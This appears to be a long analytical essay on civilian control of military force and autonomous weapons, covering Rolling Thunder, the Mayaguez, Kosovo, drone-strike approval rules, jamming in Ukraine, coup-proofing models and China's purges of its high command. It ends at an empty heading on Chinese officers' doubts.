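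But one reason Johnson kept close control was to avoid bringing China or the Soviet Union directly into the war, as Berg, an Air Force officer, explains. No air commander could weigh that risk for him. China had sent a large army into Korea in 1950, and Johnson kept American bombers at least 25 miles from most of the Chinese border.

Johnson had much less control over the bombing of North Vietnam than he claimed. HistoryNet's account of the campaign repeats his boast that his pilots couldn't hit an outhouse without his permission. American aircraft flew about 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, but only about 1,000 were against the 22 fixed targets the White House had authorised. Most of the others searched for trucks and supplies along roads, and Johnson decided where those crews could search but did not select the individual trucks.

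Some of the strictness came from the armed forces themselves. The White House told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, and lower-ranking commanders, afraid of being involved in an incident, turned this into a ban.

Parks thinks that Rolling Thunder would "undoubtedly" have ended well if the White House had taken advice on the law of war, which permitted strikes on many of the forbidden targets. That is far too confident, because the war in the South was largely a guerrilla war until 1968 and did not depend heavily on northern industry. Rolling Thunder is also weak evidence of how better communications change a president's behavior. Johnson could have sent a weekly list of targets by telegraph, and he would probably have wanted one whatever equipment he had.

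### The Mayaguez and Kosovo

The communications link mattered more in May 1975, when Cambodia's communist government seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, with its captain and 38 crewmen. President Gerald Ford ordered aircraft to stop boats from taking the crew to the mainland. A pilot then reported what looked like Westerners on a fishing boat, and the report reached the White House in time for Ford to have the boat spared. The crew were on board, so Ford's interference in the pilot's work probably saved their lives.

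Marines landed on the island of Koh Tang to rescue the crew, who were not there, and met much stronger resistance than they expected. Cambodia released the crew unharmed, but 41 American servicemen died, including 23 in a helicopter crash, according to HistoryNet. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) quotes the writer Ralph Wetterhahn, who described the fight on the island as "micromanaged" from the president's office.

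Christopher Lamb, who wrote a book on the crisis, places much of the fault on how little commanders questioned their orders. In a summary of his lessons by the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, he argues that questioning them in light of the difficulties they faced would quickly have exposed false assumptions. Better communications had made it easy to send orders to the region, but had not made officers more willing to report their doubts. The Marines left three of their men behind, and the Cambodians are believed to have killed them.

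In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Allied governments had to agree on the strategy, and some were reluctant to attack anything except the forces driving people from their homes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The NATO Way of War* reported that Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told senators he would have gone for "the head of the snake" at the start. Another general called the campaign "Constant Drizzle", in contrast to Instant Thunder, an early plan for the 1991 Gulf War.

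Short's closest supervisor was Army General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander. *Short's View of the Air Campaign*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the two spoke by video every day and that Clark told Short each time that Serb forces in Kosovo were the top priority. Clark had also urged Short before the war to fly aircraft low, but Short kept them above 15,000 feet. The daily video calls therefore gave Clark more influence over what the aircraft attacked than over how they flew.

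The Hoover Institution published an argument that the friction behind the complaints about Kosovo came from the difficulty of fighting as a coalition and from changing technology, not from civilian micromanagement. This is a better explanation than meddling by Washington, since even a president who never picked a target would have needed the allies' consent, but it doesn't show that the allies' limits were wise.

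### Drone strikes and the president's approval

Video from Predator drones allowed civilians to demand much more certainty before a strike. A Predator crew could watch a house for hours and send the video to a headquarters on another continent, whereas an F-105 pilot over North Vietnam might have seen his target for a few seconds.

In 2013 President Obama approved written rules for attacking suspected terrorists away from recognised war zones. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the department that proposed a target first judged whether attacking it was lawful. Several agencies then reviewed the proposal, and the president had final authority. A strike on a senior terrorist required "near certainty" that he had been correctly identified and that no civilians would be hurt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for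 Deadly RPA Strikes Released*.

Later presidents repeatedly changed who had to approve a strike:

| Year | President | Approval of strikes away from war zones |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Obama | Review by several agencies, with the last word for the president |
| 2017 | Trump | Lower-level officials have more freedom |
| 2022 | Biden | President must approve each suspect before he goes on the target list |
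| 2025 | Trump | Commanders again have more freedom |

The White House (2017) replaced Obama's rules outright. Biden's memorandum required the president's permission for strikes in every country except Iraq and Syria, according to *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (Kokotakis, 2023). The Independent's *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use* cited officials as saying that Biden's rules returned policy to roughly where Obama had left it. In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the rules again and widened the range of people American forces could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

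*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (Air Force Times, 2025) cites an official who said military leaders had complained that the White House was too involved and that waiting for approval let terrorists get away. The complaint is plausible, because a man in a car may be gone within minutes. But this account comes from an administration explaining why it had dropped its predecessor's rules, and it includes no count of missed targets.

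Robert Gates, Obama's first defense secretary, recalls in PBS's *Hagel's exit and the uneasy White House-Pentagon relationship* (2014) that he found a telephone at the special operations headquarters in Kabul that connected directly to a senior White House official, and had it torn out while he stood there. He also said that White House staff had called four-star generals about strategy and tactics. *Gates and Panetta Blast Obama for Micromanaging Military* (2014) reports that Gates and his successor, Leon Panetta, both accused the White House of micromanagement.

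Gates was also a civilian, and he was defending his place in the chain of command against other civilians. A phone line can therefore strengthen civilian control overall while weakening the civilian who is legally in charge.

### The cost of watching

In Peter Feaver's theory, whether officers shirk depends partly on how likely civilians are to catch and punish them. Civilians affect that likelihood by choosing how closely to monitor officers. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the theory holds that civilians monitor less when monitoring is burdensome.

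Live video can help a president control a general by making punishment for disobedience more likely, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the general would gain 10 units of satisfaction from an extra raid that the president doesn't want, and punishment would take away 50. He will hold back only if the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If Washington knows only what he reports, the chance may be 10 per cent, so he orders the raid. Live video may raise it to 60 per cent, in which case he obeys.

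The president makes a similar calculation. If the raid would do 30 units of harm to his policy, he won't accept a burden of 40 units to prevent it, but he will accept a burden of 5. He should therefore monitor more when monitoring becomes easier.

Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, add that they expect officers who see their independence disappearing to bargain more, tacitly, over how many forces the president commits to a crisis. They find support for this in limited uses of force from different technological eras. Monitoring can thus shift a dispute to an earlier stage without ending it. For example, an air commander who expects Washington to choose his targets might insist on twice as many aircraft before the campaign begins.

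Live video was available throughout the changes in the rules on drone strikes, so the ease of monitoring strikes can't explain why Trump gave commanders more freedom in 2017 and 2025. Feaver's theory also includes how far civilians and officers disagree, and Trump may have wanted much the same strikes as his commanders. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone measures the disagreement independently.

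A president's time also remains limited, however cheap video becomes. Spending two minutes on each sortie over North Vietnam in 1966 would have taken Johnson 3,533 hours, or about 88 40-hour weeks. Leaders can supervise only a few decisions, which is probably the main reason that constant micromanagement is rarer than the stories about it suggest.

### A link, no link and rules fixed in advance

Remotely flown aircraft are easy to monitor because their crews already need video to fly them. Sending the same video to another room takes little extra effort, and an inquiry can use a recording to check what the crew saw. The president also does not put a pilot at risk. North Vietnam held captured American airmen and threatened to try some as war criminals, which gave Johnson a problem that losing a drone would not have caused. Leaders who want control should therefore favor these aircraft, although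 they may also buy them for unrelated reasons, as Gates did.

If jamming cuts a weapon's communications link, commanders can no longer monitor it. This matters most for a drone that has to search for its targets, because the people who approved the launch don't know exactly what it will attack and can't call it back if a ceasefire begins ten minutes later. Even with limits on the search, a cautious leader would have good reason to refuse such a weapon for all but the most urgent missions.

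Civilians can exercise control while a weapon is being designed if its software follows rules fixed in advance. Some of Johnson's conditions would be easy to program. When he authorised attacks on fuel depots near Hanoi and Haiphong in 1966, he required clear weather and a single approach that avoided populated areas. Engineers could program a drone not to attack through cloud and not to leave its approved route. The software would also apply the rules as written, whereas nervous commanders turned advice to avoid a town into a ban, and officers who disagree with a policy may stretch its rules.

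But the rules would be only as good as the judgement behind them. An enemy who learned that drones never fire near schools could park launchers beside schools, as the North Vietnamese did with their missiles. A pilot or commander might notice the trick on the first day and ask for new orders, while the software would keep applying the old rules until somebody changed it.

Fixed rules also change whom civilians have to monitor. An engineer who defines "populated area" in the software may have more influence over an attack than the colonel who launches it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about a supplier's power to build its own limits into a model. A president who disliked depending on generals for information could come to depend on programmers, whose work he understands even less.

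Feaver's theory therefore predicts that civilian control will favour uncrewed systems with a reliable link and resist those without one, unless leaders trust the rules in the software. Jamming pushes the other way in war, because a force that insists on a link will lose drones whenever the enemy breaks it. (Rulers who fear coups have another reason to care about communications, since officers can use them to conspire.)

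### Jamming in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio signals that control drones, which gives both sides a strong reason to use weapons that need less contact with an operator. One common solution is software that tracks a target after the operator has chosen it, so the drone can finish the attack if the signal fails.

When a drone continues its attack after jamming cuts its link, the operator gives up more control the farther the drone is from its target. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from a tank reaches it in 20 seconds, and the scene will usually be much as the operator last saw it. From 10 kilometres away, the flight takes nearly seven minutes, and the tank may have moved behind a bus. The drone would then have to search for it again by itself, which is much closer to choosing a target.

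Since 2024 both armies have also avoided the choice by using many drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it lets a person see the target until impact. Jamming has therefore increased demand for secure links as well as for autonomy.

Ukraine's points scheme gives crews a reason to prefer weapons with a video link, even without instructions from a minister, because units have to prove their hits with video. A drone that attacks out of contact sends no picture of the result, so its crew may need a second drone to film it.

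The war in Ukraine supports the prediction that jamming pushes forces towards autonomy, but it is much weaker evidence that civilian leaders resist this. Crews may choose cable-guided drones because they hit more often, and may keep choosing targets themselves because the software still makes too many mistakes. If Ukrainian intelligence is right that Russia's V2U can find and attack targets without an operator, Moscow has accepted at least one weapon that it can't supervise after launch. Better evidence of civilian restraint would be a minister who forbade an autonomous mode that had worked in trials, even though his troops were losing drones to jamming and asking to use it.

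### What a legislature can inspect

Congress has had some success making presidents explain written rules. A law for fiscal 2014 required the Department of Defense's *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations*, which set out how officials decided whether they could target a person outside the United States and Afghanistan. Under a later law, the White House (2022) notified Congress that Biden had approved new rules on strikes. Members could read a phrase such as "near certainty" and argue about whether it was strict enough.

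Members of Congress would find it much harder to inspect the same standard in software. A drone might fire only when its program gave an object a score of at least 0.95 for resembling a launcher. If engineers lowered the threshold to 0.85, the drone might attack more launchers but also ten times as many civilian trucks. The written policy would not change, so it isn't clear that anyone would have to notify Congress. Even members who saw the code might learn little from it, because a neural network's behaviour depends on huge numbers of values set during training.

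In *Accountability in Data Centric Warfare*, Lisa Ling questions whether effective oversight of such systems is possible. She worked on the military networks behind drone operations, so she knows how many people and machines contribute to a strike. Her doubt is reasonable if legislators try to follow every step, but they could judge a weapon by its results without understanding its code. They could require the Pentagon to run each new version through the same scenarios and report how often it attacked the wrong target.

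The White House can order such tests itself, while Congress has to get the results from the agencies it is supposed to oversee. The Senate committee's 2026 proposal to require human judgment by law would not remove that disadvantage. Congress would need testers who don't answer to the people buying the weapon. The obvious place to find them is the Pentagon's independent testing office, but it has lost most of its staff.

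## Coup-proofing and rulers' fear of their own forces

A ruler who loses control of his army may die, so he has more to fear than an elected president, who may face an inquiry after losing control of a military operation. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. Hafez al-Assad and Saddam Hussein learned how to make a coup very difficult. Assad seized power in Syria in 1970 and kept it until he died in 2000. Saddam became president of Iraq in 1979, survived defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and fell only when the United States invaded in 2003.

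### How rulers guard against coups

James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, found similar arrangements in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Each regime gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or to members of a trusted tribe or sect. It built a second armed force alongside the regular army. It also set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another and reported to the leadership through separate channels. Each regime encouraged expertise in the regular army and funded all these measures.

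In a coup-proofed country, a tank colonel who wants to seize the palace has to get past a guard force with its own tanks. He also needs other commanders to join him, but any of them, or an agency he has never heard of, might report him.

*Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016), a review of the research, describes further methods. Rulers purge rivals, promote officers for loyalty, and move commanders from post to post before they can form close ties with their troops. They also stop different branches from communicating or training together, because officers who never meet find it hard to plot.

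Whether these methods work is less certain than the long careers of Assad and Saddam suggest. One statistical study in Sudduth's review found fewer attempted and successful coups where paramilitary forces were large compared with the army. It also found that the number of separate military organisations made no difference. Another study found the fewest attempts where forces were moderately divided, but no effect on whether coups succeeded. The political scientist Erica De Bruin disagrees on that last point. Coups succeed less often against rulers who have guards and militarised police outside the army's command, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, an interview about her book. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated methods give rulers more time but leave the risk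 of a coup high.

Building a rival force is also dangerous, because the army may strike before that force is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) describes this risk of retaliation as significant. The officers who overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 counted his growing presidential guard among their grievances. A guard of armed machines would give officers the same reason to act, though they would have less time if the ruler could buy it ready-made from abroad. Some rulers use a political party as a counterweight instead. Those who create one while in office tend to face fewer coups, according to *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009).

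### The shortage of trusted people

Quinlivan shows that a ruler can fill only a limited number of posts with people he trusts. Keeping order by force may take 20 members of the security forces for every 1,000 inhabitants, as it did in Northern Ireland. Assad's Alawite sect made up 12 per cent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied only 13.7 members per 1,000 inhabitants.

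Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was far smaller. It had about 22,000 members in the late 1990s, or 0.1 per cent of Iraq's roughly 22 million people, and some 3,000 of them were men aged 20 to 39. Quinlivan calculates that a community must have more than 70,000 members to provide the roughly 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers a division needs, even if every man in that age group serves. Saddam could not have filled a third of a division from his tribe, and such rulers have to arm people they don't trust if they want to fight a large war.

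Machines might ease this shortage. If one trusted man could direct ten armed machines, 3,000 men could direct 30,000. This is probably the best reason to expect a ruler who fears coups to want automation. The machines would need a good deal of autonomy, because nobody can steer ten by hand. But a small tribe may not include enough engineers to keep them working.

### What coup-proofing costs in battle

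Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army*, developed from her 2011 doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq to find out why some authoritarian armies fight much better than others. She argues that the difference depends on how leaders intervene in promotions, training, command and the flow of information, rather than how much they intervene. Leaders who want an army that can fight promote good commanders, make training realistic, let officers in the field make decisions, and encourage units to share what they know. Leaders who mainly fear a coup do the opposite in all four areas.

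The two Vietnams had similar wealth, populations and colonial histories, and political leaders interfered heavily in both armies. South Vietnam also received enormous American aid, but its leaders promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and communication, and centralised decisions. Its army generally fought badly. At Ap Bac in January 1963, a much larger South Vietnamese force with armoured vehicles and American helicopters failed to defeat about 350 guerrillas. The leaders' methods of control also failed to protect President Ngo Dinh Diem, who was overthrown by his own generals and killed that November.

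South Vietnam's 1st Division was an exception. The country's leaders treated it much more as the North treated its own army, and Talmadge finds that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. This is strong evidence for her argument, because the division shared a country, a culture and an enemy with the units that fought badly. The division was based near Hue, about 600 kilometres from Saigon, so it was poorly placed to seize the capital. That may be one reason leaders were willing to let it become effective.

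Sudduth cites a quantitative study of battles between 1965 and 1999, which found that attackers who had coup-proofed more than their opponents lost more soldiers for each defender they killed.

A ruler can relax these controls if he begins to fear a foreign enemy more than his own officers. Talmadge (2013) shows in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that Iraq's army fought quite effectively in the last years of its war with Iran, after Saddam changed his mind about which threats mattered. This supports the view that rivalry eventually overrides domestic resistance, but in Iraq this happened only after six years of mostly bloody stalemate.

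These controls could also slow automation in a country whose ruler wants it. Software that merges sensor feeds is of little use if the air force won't share its radar data with the army. An autonomous weapon needs realistic trials with the units that will use it, and a ruler who bans joint exercises makes such trials almost impossible. Horowitz's theory would predict slow adoption for this reason, even if the machines were cheap.

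### The guardianship dilemma as a model

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a simple model to argue that a serious foreign threat can keep the army loyal, although the dilemma seems to imply that rulers are in most danger of a coup when such a threat makes them strengthen the army.

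In the model, a ruler hires a general and gives her troops and weapons. Her strength, s, is her competence multiplied by her resources. The ruler's own defences have strength 1. An enemy outside the government, such as a foreign army or a rebel movement, has strength T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the general defeats the outside enemy with probability s/(s + T).

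Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, her present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs her c. She gets nothing if the coup fails or if the outside enemy wins. She therefore compares two amounts:

- Loyalty: b × s/(s + T)
- A coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

She stays loyal if T is at least (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

For example, suppose s is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, which makes the threshold 8. If the enemy's strength is 2, loyalty is worth 0.33 to her and a coup 0.43, so she rebels. If the enemy's strength is 12, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so she stays loyal rather than risk her life for power that the enemy would probably take from her.

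McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup. He can choose a general from a group that already does well under his rule, or he can limit her resources, although this may leave the country poorly defended. The danger comes when the general knows more about the enemy than he does. If he arms her for a large threat and she discovers that it is small, she may turn on him, but if he arms her only for a small threat, she stays loyal but may lose the war.

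McMahon and Slantchev also argue that a ruler should always hire the most competent general available. Competence costs him nothing and weapons are expensive, so he does better with a good general and fewer tanks than with a bad general and more. This is hard to reconcile with South Vietnam, where leaders passed over good commanders. The model leaves out much of what makes a talented officer dangerous, such as the ability to win over other officers in secret. McMahon and Slantchev stress that it is not a general model of coups.

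Extending their model shows why it matters who controls the machines. Suppose armed machines around the palace raise the ruler's defences from 1 to 3. The general's chance of a successful coup falls from 80 to 57 per cent, and even against the weak enemy she now does better by staying loyal (0.33 against 0.28). But if the ruler gives the machines to the general and they double her strength to 8, she will stay loyal only against an enemy with a strength of at least 23.

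McMahon and Slantchev accept that some weapons help against an outside enemy but are not much use in a coup, and suggest submarines and fighter jets as possible examples. Fighter jets are the weaker example, because military aircraft can be turned against a ruler, as when two South Vietnamese air force pilots bombed Diem's palace in 1962. Small attack drones would suit a plotter even better than aircraft, because he could hide them near the capital and would not need an airfield.

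### Armies that stand aside

An army can also bring a ruler down by declining to defend the government against crowds or rebels. Paine (2022) adds this choice to the theory in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. A competent army often survives the change of regime intact. In Egypt in 2011, the army did not save President Hosni Mubarak from mass protests, and its generals governed the country after he resigned.

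Paine argues that a ruler fears a competent army mainly because it can do well without him, and less because it might stage a coup. The army will fight hard for him only if the opposition is so radical that it threatens everyone in the elite. Unlike in McMahon and Slantchev's model, a large outside threat is therefore not enough to make the army loyal, because loyalty also depends on what the rebels plan to do with the officers after winning.

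This gives a ruler a stronger reason to want robots, since they have no careers to protect under the next government, though their operators do.

### When machines become too dangerous

Suppose a ruler is considering three ways to survive the next ten years. The first is to keep a competent army, which protects him well from rebels and foreign enemies but is more likely to stage a coup. The second is to keep a weak army led by loyal officers, which is less likely to stage a coup but protects him less well. The third is to give the weak army machines that fight as well as competent soldiers.

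| Option | Chance of avoiding a coup | Chance of surviving outside threats | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent army | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Loyal weak army | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Loyal weak army with machines that nobody can seize | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

The machines give the ruler the best chance of survival, 85.5 per cent, if we ignore the risk that whoever holds their control codes turns them on him. If the chance of this is r, his overall chance of survival is 85.5 per cent × (1 − r). At r = 10 per cent it is 77 per cent, and at 15.8 per cent it is 72 per cent, the same as with a competent army. Beyond that, he should choose the competent army. If he can't get one, perhaps because he has already purged the good officers, he should keep the machines unless r exceeds 22.2 per cent, when he is safer with the weak army alone.

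Paine's point changes the result. If there is also a 15 per cent chance that the competent army stands aside in a revolt, the ruler's chance of survival with it drops to 61.2 per cent. The weak army then becomes the better alternative to the machines, and he should accept the machines if the risk of seizure is below 22.2 per cent.

The choice between the machines and a competent army could easily depend on how many people have access to the codes. If each person has an independent 3 per cent chance of seizing the machines, the total risk is 14.1 per cent with five people and 16.7 per cent with six. In the original example, the army becomes the better choice once a sixth person has access. The ruler could require two people to enter their codes together, but rebels might then disable the whole force by killing one of them.

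The machines also have to be effective. If they raised the weak army's chance of surviving outside threats only from 70 to 75 per cent, the overall figure would be 71.25 per cent. The competent army in the table would be the better choice even if nobody could seize the machines.

### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and alliances

Rulers who have weakened their armies seem to look for ways to compensate. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2015) tested this with global data from 1970 to 2001 and found that coup-proofed states were more likely to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to form alliances. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who feared that a bigger conventional army would endanger him at home. His government ordered the use of chemical weapons to help his existing forces against Iran.

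Secret weapons programmes make such data unreliable. Some sources list Peru as having sought chemical weapons, but none of the experts consulted for the study could say whether it had. Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue that secrecy more likely hid the pattern they were looking for than created it. The causation behind the finding on alliances may also be reversed, since Hillel Frisch has argued that a ruler with a powerful patron can risk dividing his army. The study did not test other substitutes, such as proxy forces.

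Autonomous weapons partly fit this pattern, because they could give a ruler fighting power without a large and capable officer corps. But they would be more useful to a plotter than nuclear weapons. A nuclear warhead is of little use for seizing a television station or arresting a cabinet, and a ruler can keep his warheads at a few sites under guards he has picked himself. Attack drones strengthen a weak army only if many units carry them, and any of those units could use one to attack the ruler.

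Nuclear weapons can also deter an invader without being used, while drones have to work in battle against an enemy who jams and deceives them. Keeping drones effective takes frequent software updates, practice and honest reports of failure, and coup-proofed armies are usually bad at all three. The best substitutes would be autonomous weapons that stay far from the capital and need few people, such as uncrewed submarines or missile batteries on a distant border.

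### Two opposite predictions

Fear of a coup can lead rulers to opposite conclusions about autonomous weapons. A ruler who distrusts his officers has reason to replace them with machines, the danger that *AI-enabled coups* describes.

But a ruler who distrusts anyone with independent force has reason to forbid weapons that act without his orders. In Talmadge's account, leaders who use the worst practices keep decisions for themselves and restrict what commanders may do. A ruler who makes a colonel ask permission to move a battalion is unlikely to give him fifty drones that choose their own targets out of radio contact. He will want a link to every weapon and someone he trusts watching it, even if jamming makes weapons that need a link less effective.

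Both predictions could be right in the same country. The ruler might give autonomous machines to his palace guard and keep the codes in his own office, while allowing the regular army only drones that people steer. The army would then be slower than its foreign rivals to delegate to machines, and the guard might be quicker. If a foreign enemy came close to winning, the ruler might relax the army's rules, as Saddam did.

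No published study seems to have tested directly whether coup risk makes states more or less likely to acquire autonomous weapons. The closest work, *AI-enabled coups*, is an argument about what future AI could make possible. Researchers have measures of coup risk and of how far rulers divide their forces, but they would struggle to measure autonomy because it may be a software setting that outsiders can't see.

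Researchers might learn more by finding out which forces, if any, receive autonomous weapons first. If palace guards got them years before the regular army, that would suggest rulers see them as a replacement for untrustworthy soldiers. If coup-prone states refused them for all their forces while similar states with secure rulers bought them, fear of independent force would be the better explanation. If the regular army got them first, with its own officers holding the codes, fear of a coup would probably not have been a strong brake.

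## How the brakes differ between democracies and autocracies

Most governments have a domestic reason to want machines that fight. Voters in democracies dislike military casualties, and autocrats may not trust their own soldiers. Scholars disagree about which motive is stronger.

### Distrust and casualties

Michael Horowitz thought that discussions of military robots focused too much on rich democracies such as the United States. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), he argued that autocracies may want AI weapons more than democracies do because their leaders trust their own people less. Heather Roff expected dictators to want them for the same reason. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) made a similar point about drones and control at home. China flew surveillance drones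 over Xinjiang during unrest in 2014, and armed drones would let a dictator go beyond surveillance, according to Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*.

Sauer and Schörnig, in *Killer drones*, observed that democracies were leading the development of uncrewed military systems, and attributed this to their desire for few dead soldiers, low costs and weapons precise enough to spare civilians. They also questioned the theory that democracy makes states more peaceful, since a leader who risks none of his own citizens' lives has less to fear from voters. Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) adds a financial motive. Where the rich pay most of the taxes, the average voter gets cheap protection if the state buys equipment instead of conscripting him.

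Leaders who fear casualties and leaders who distrust their own soldiers have reasons to want different machines. Remote control protects pilots about as well as full autonomy does, so it is enough for a president who worries about casualties. It is much less useful to a dictator who worries that the pilot will disobey. If both motives are real, we should expect democracies to buy uncrewed systems eagerly but have less reason to delegate decisions to them, while autocracies should want to delegate decisions as well.

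### Which countries bought armed drones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic data set of which countries had drones and tested whether threats, type of government and technical ability explained the pattern. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, but threats did not explain everything. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian rule. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies each have their own incentives.

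In a later study, *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) reached a different conclusion. They followed countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that type of government had no significant effect on whether they pursued or obtained armed drones through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. DroneXL (2020) reports that 11 of the 18 countries that acquired them by 2019 bought from China, and that non-democracies were four times as likely as democracies to acquire them after China entered the market.

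The three scholars attribute the change to supply. The United States was slow to export armed drones because of a 1987 agreement restricting missile technology. Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* explains that China isn't a formal member of that agreement and sold few of its drones to democracies. Autocrats may have wanted armed drones for years without finding a seller. The lack of an effect on ownership before 2011 is also weak evidence, because there were only three owners, too few for an informative statistical test.

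These studies are weak evidence about delegation because nearly all the drones they cover are remotely piloted. Nobody has published a comparable data set on which countries let weapons choose their own targets.

### What voters think of autonomous weapons

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when polled. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found 55 per cent against and 26 per cent in favour. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, and found that 61 per cent overall opposed using such weapons and 22 per cent supported it. Two thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill.

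Opposition was no weaker in autocracies, at 60 per cent in China and 59 per cent in Russia, compared with 54 per cent in Britain and 52 per cent in the United States. Online samples in China probably contain too many educated city-dwellers, and people in both autocracies may be careful about what they tell pollsters. But if the figures are roughly right, democracies and autocracies differ less in public opinion than in whether leaders have to respond to it.

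Americans were more comfortable with remote control. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent approved of US drone strikes on extremists and 35 per cent disapproved. The survey questions were too different for a close comparison, but the results fit the idea that voters want to protect soldiers and still have a person decide whom to kill.

Public opposition also depends on how the question is put. In Horowitz's experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Americans were significantly more willing to have their country develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops. Public opinion is therefore likely to restrain military automation least in a dangerous war, when competitive pressure is strongest.

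Germany shows that public unease can hold back even a remotely piloted weapon. In 2018 its parliament approved leasing Israeli Heron TP drones, which can carry missiles, but only unarmed. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, one of the governing parties, refused to arm them. A new coalition agreed in November 2021 to allow armed drones, and parliament approved the missiles in April 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks earlier, but the invasion can't be the whole explanation because the coalition agreement came before it. France, equally democratic but with a much stronger president, announced in 2017 that it would arm its drones and had done so by the end of 2019.

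### China: purges and software

Xi Jinping has shown how little he trusts his generals. In 2022 six officers joined him on the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Five have since been purged. The last two were Zhang Youxia, the top general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran operational planning. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the defence ministry announced investigations of both in January 2026 and that they lost their seats on the state version of the commission on 28 August. Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* reported that the official charges against Zhang included disloyalty and forming factions.

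Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who spent most of his career policing other officers, remain on the commission. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, pointed out in August that the party's Central Committee could fill the empty seats in a single meeting, and concluded that Xi was willing to tolerate the vacancies. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, but the commission still had only two members, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin*. This supports Lim's reading.

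A leader who distrusts his officers has a reason to want automation. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that an army short of skilled people might be more willing to rely on it. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI advice as an alternative to weak, inexperienced officers.

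Their evidence is more than 9,000 requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes these requests in more detail. One was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Such a system would suit a leadership short of officers it trusts. But most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapon. The requests are good evidence of what interests the PLA but much weaker evidence of what it uses.

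The PLA's official newspaper, by contrast, insists that a human commander must make the final decision and bear responsibility for it. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles for phrases to this effect. The share of articles mentioning AI that made this point about it rose from 4.7 per cent in 2018 (45 of 967) to 6.1 per cent in 2025 (153 of 2,513). Lim concludes that if AI is replacing commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an institution that has publicly rejected it.

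That conclusion overstates the newspaper's independence. The newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so he could probably have changed its position at any time. A commander who approved whatever the software recommended would also satisfy the newspaper's rule.

### Chinese officers' doubts

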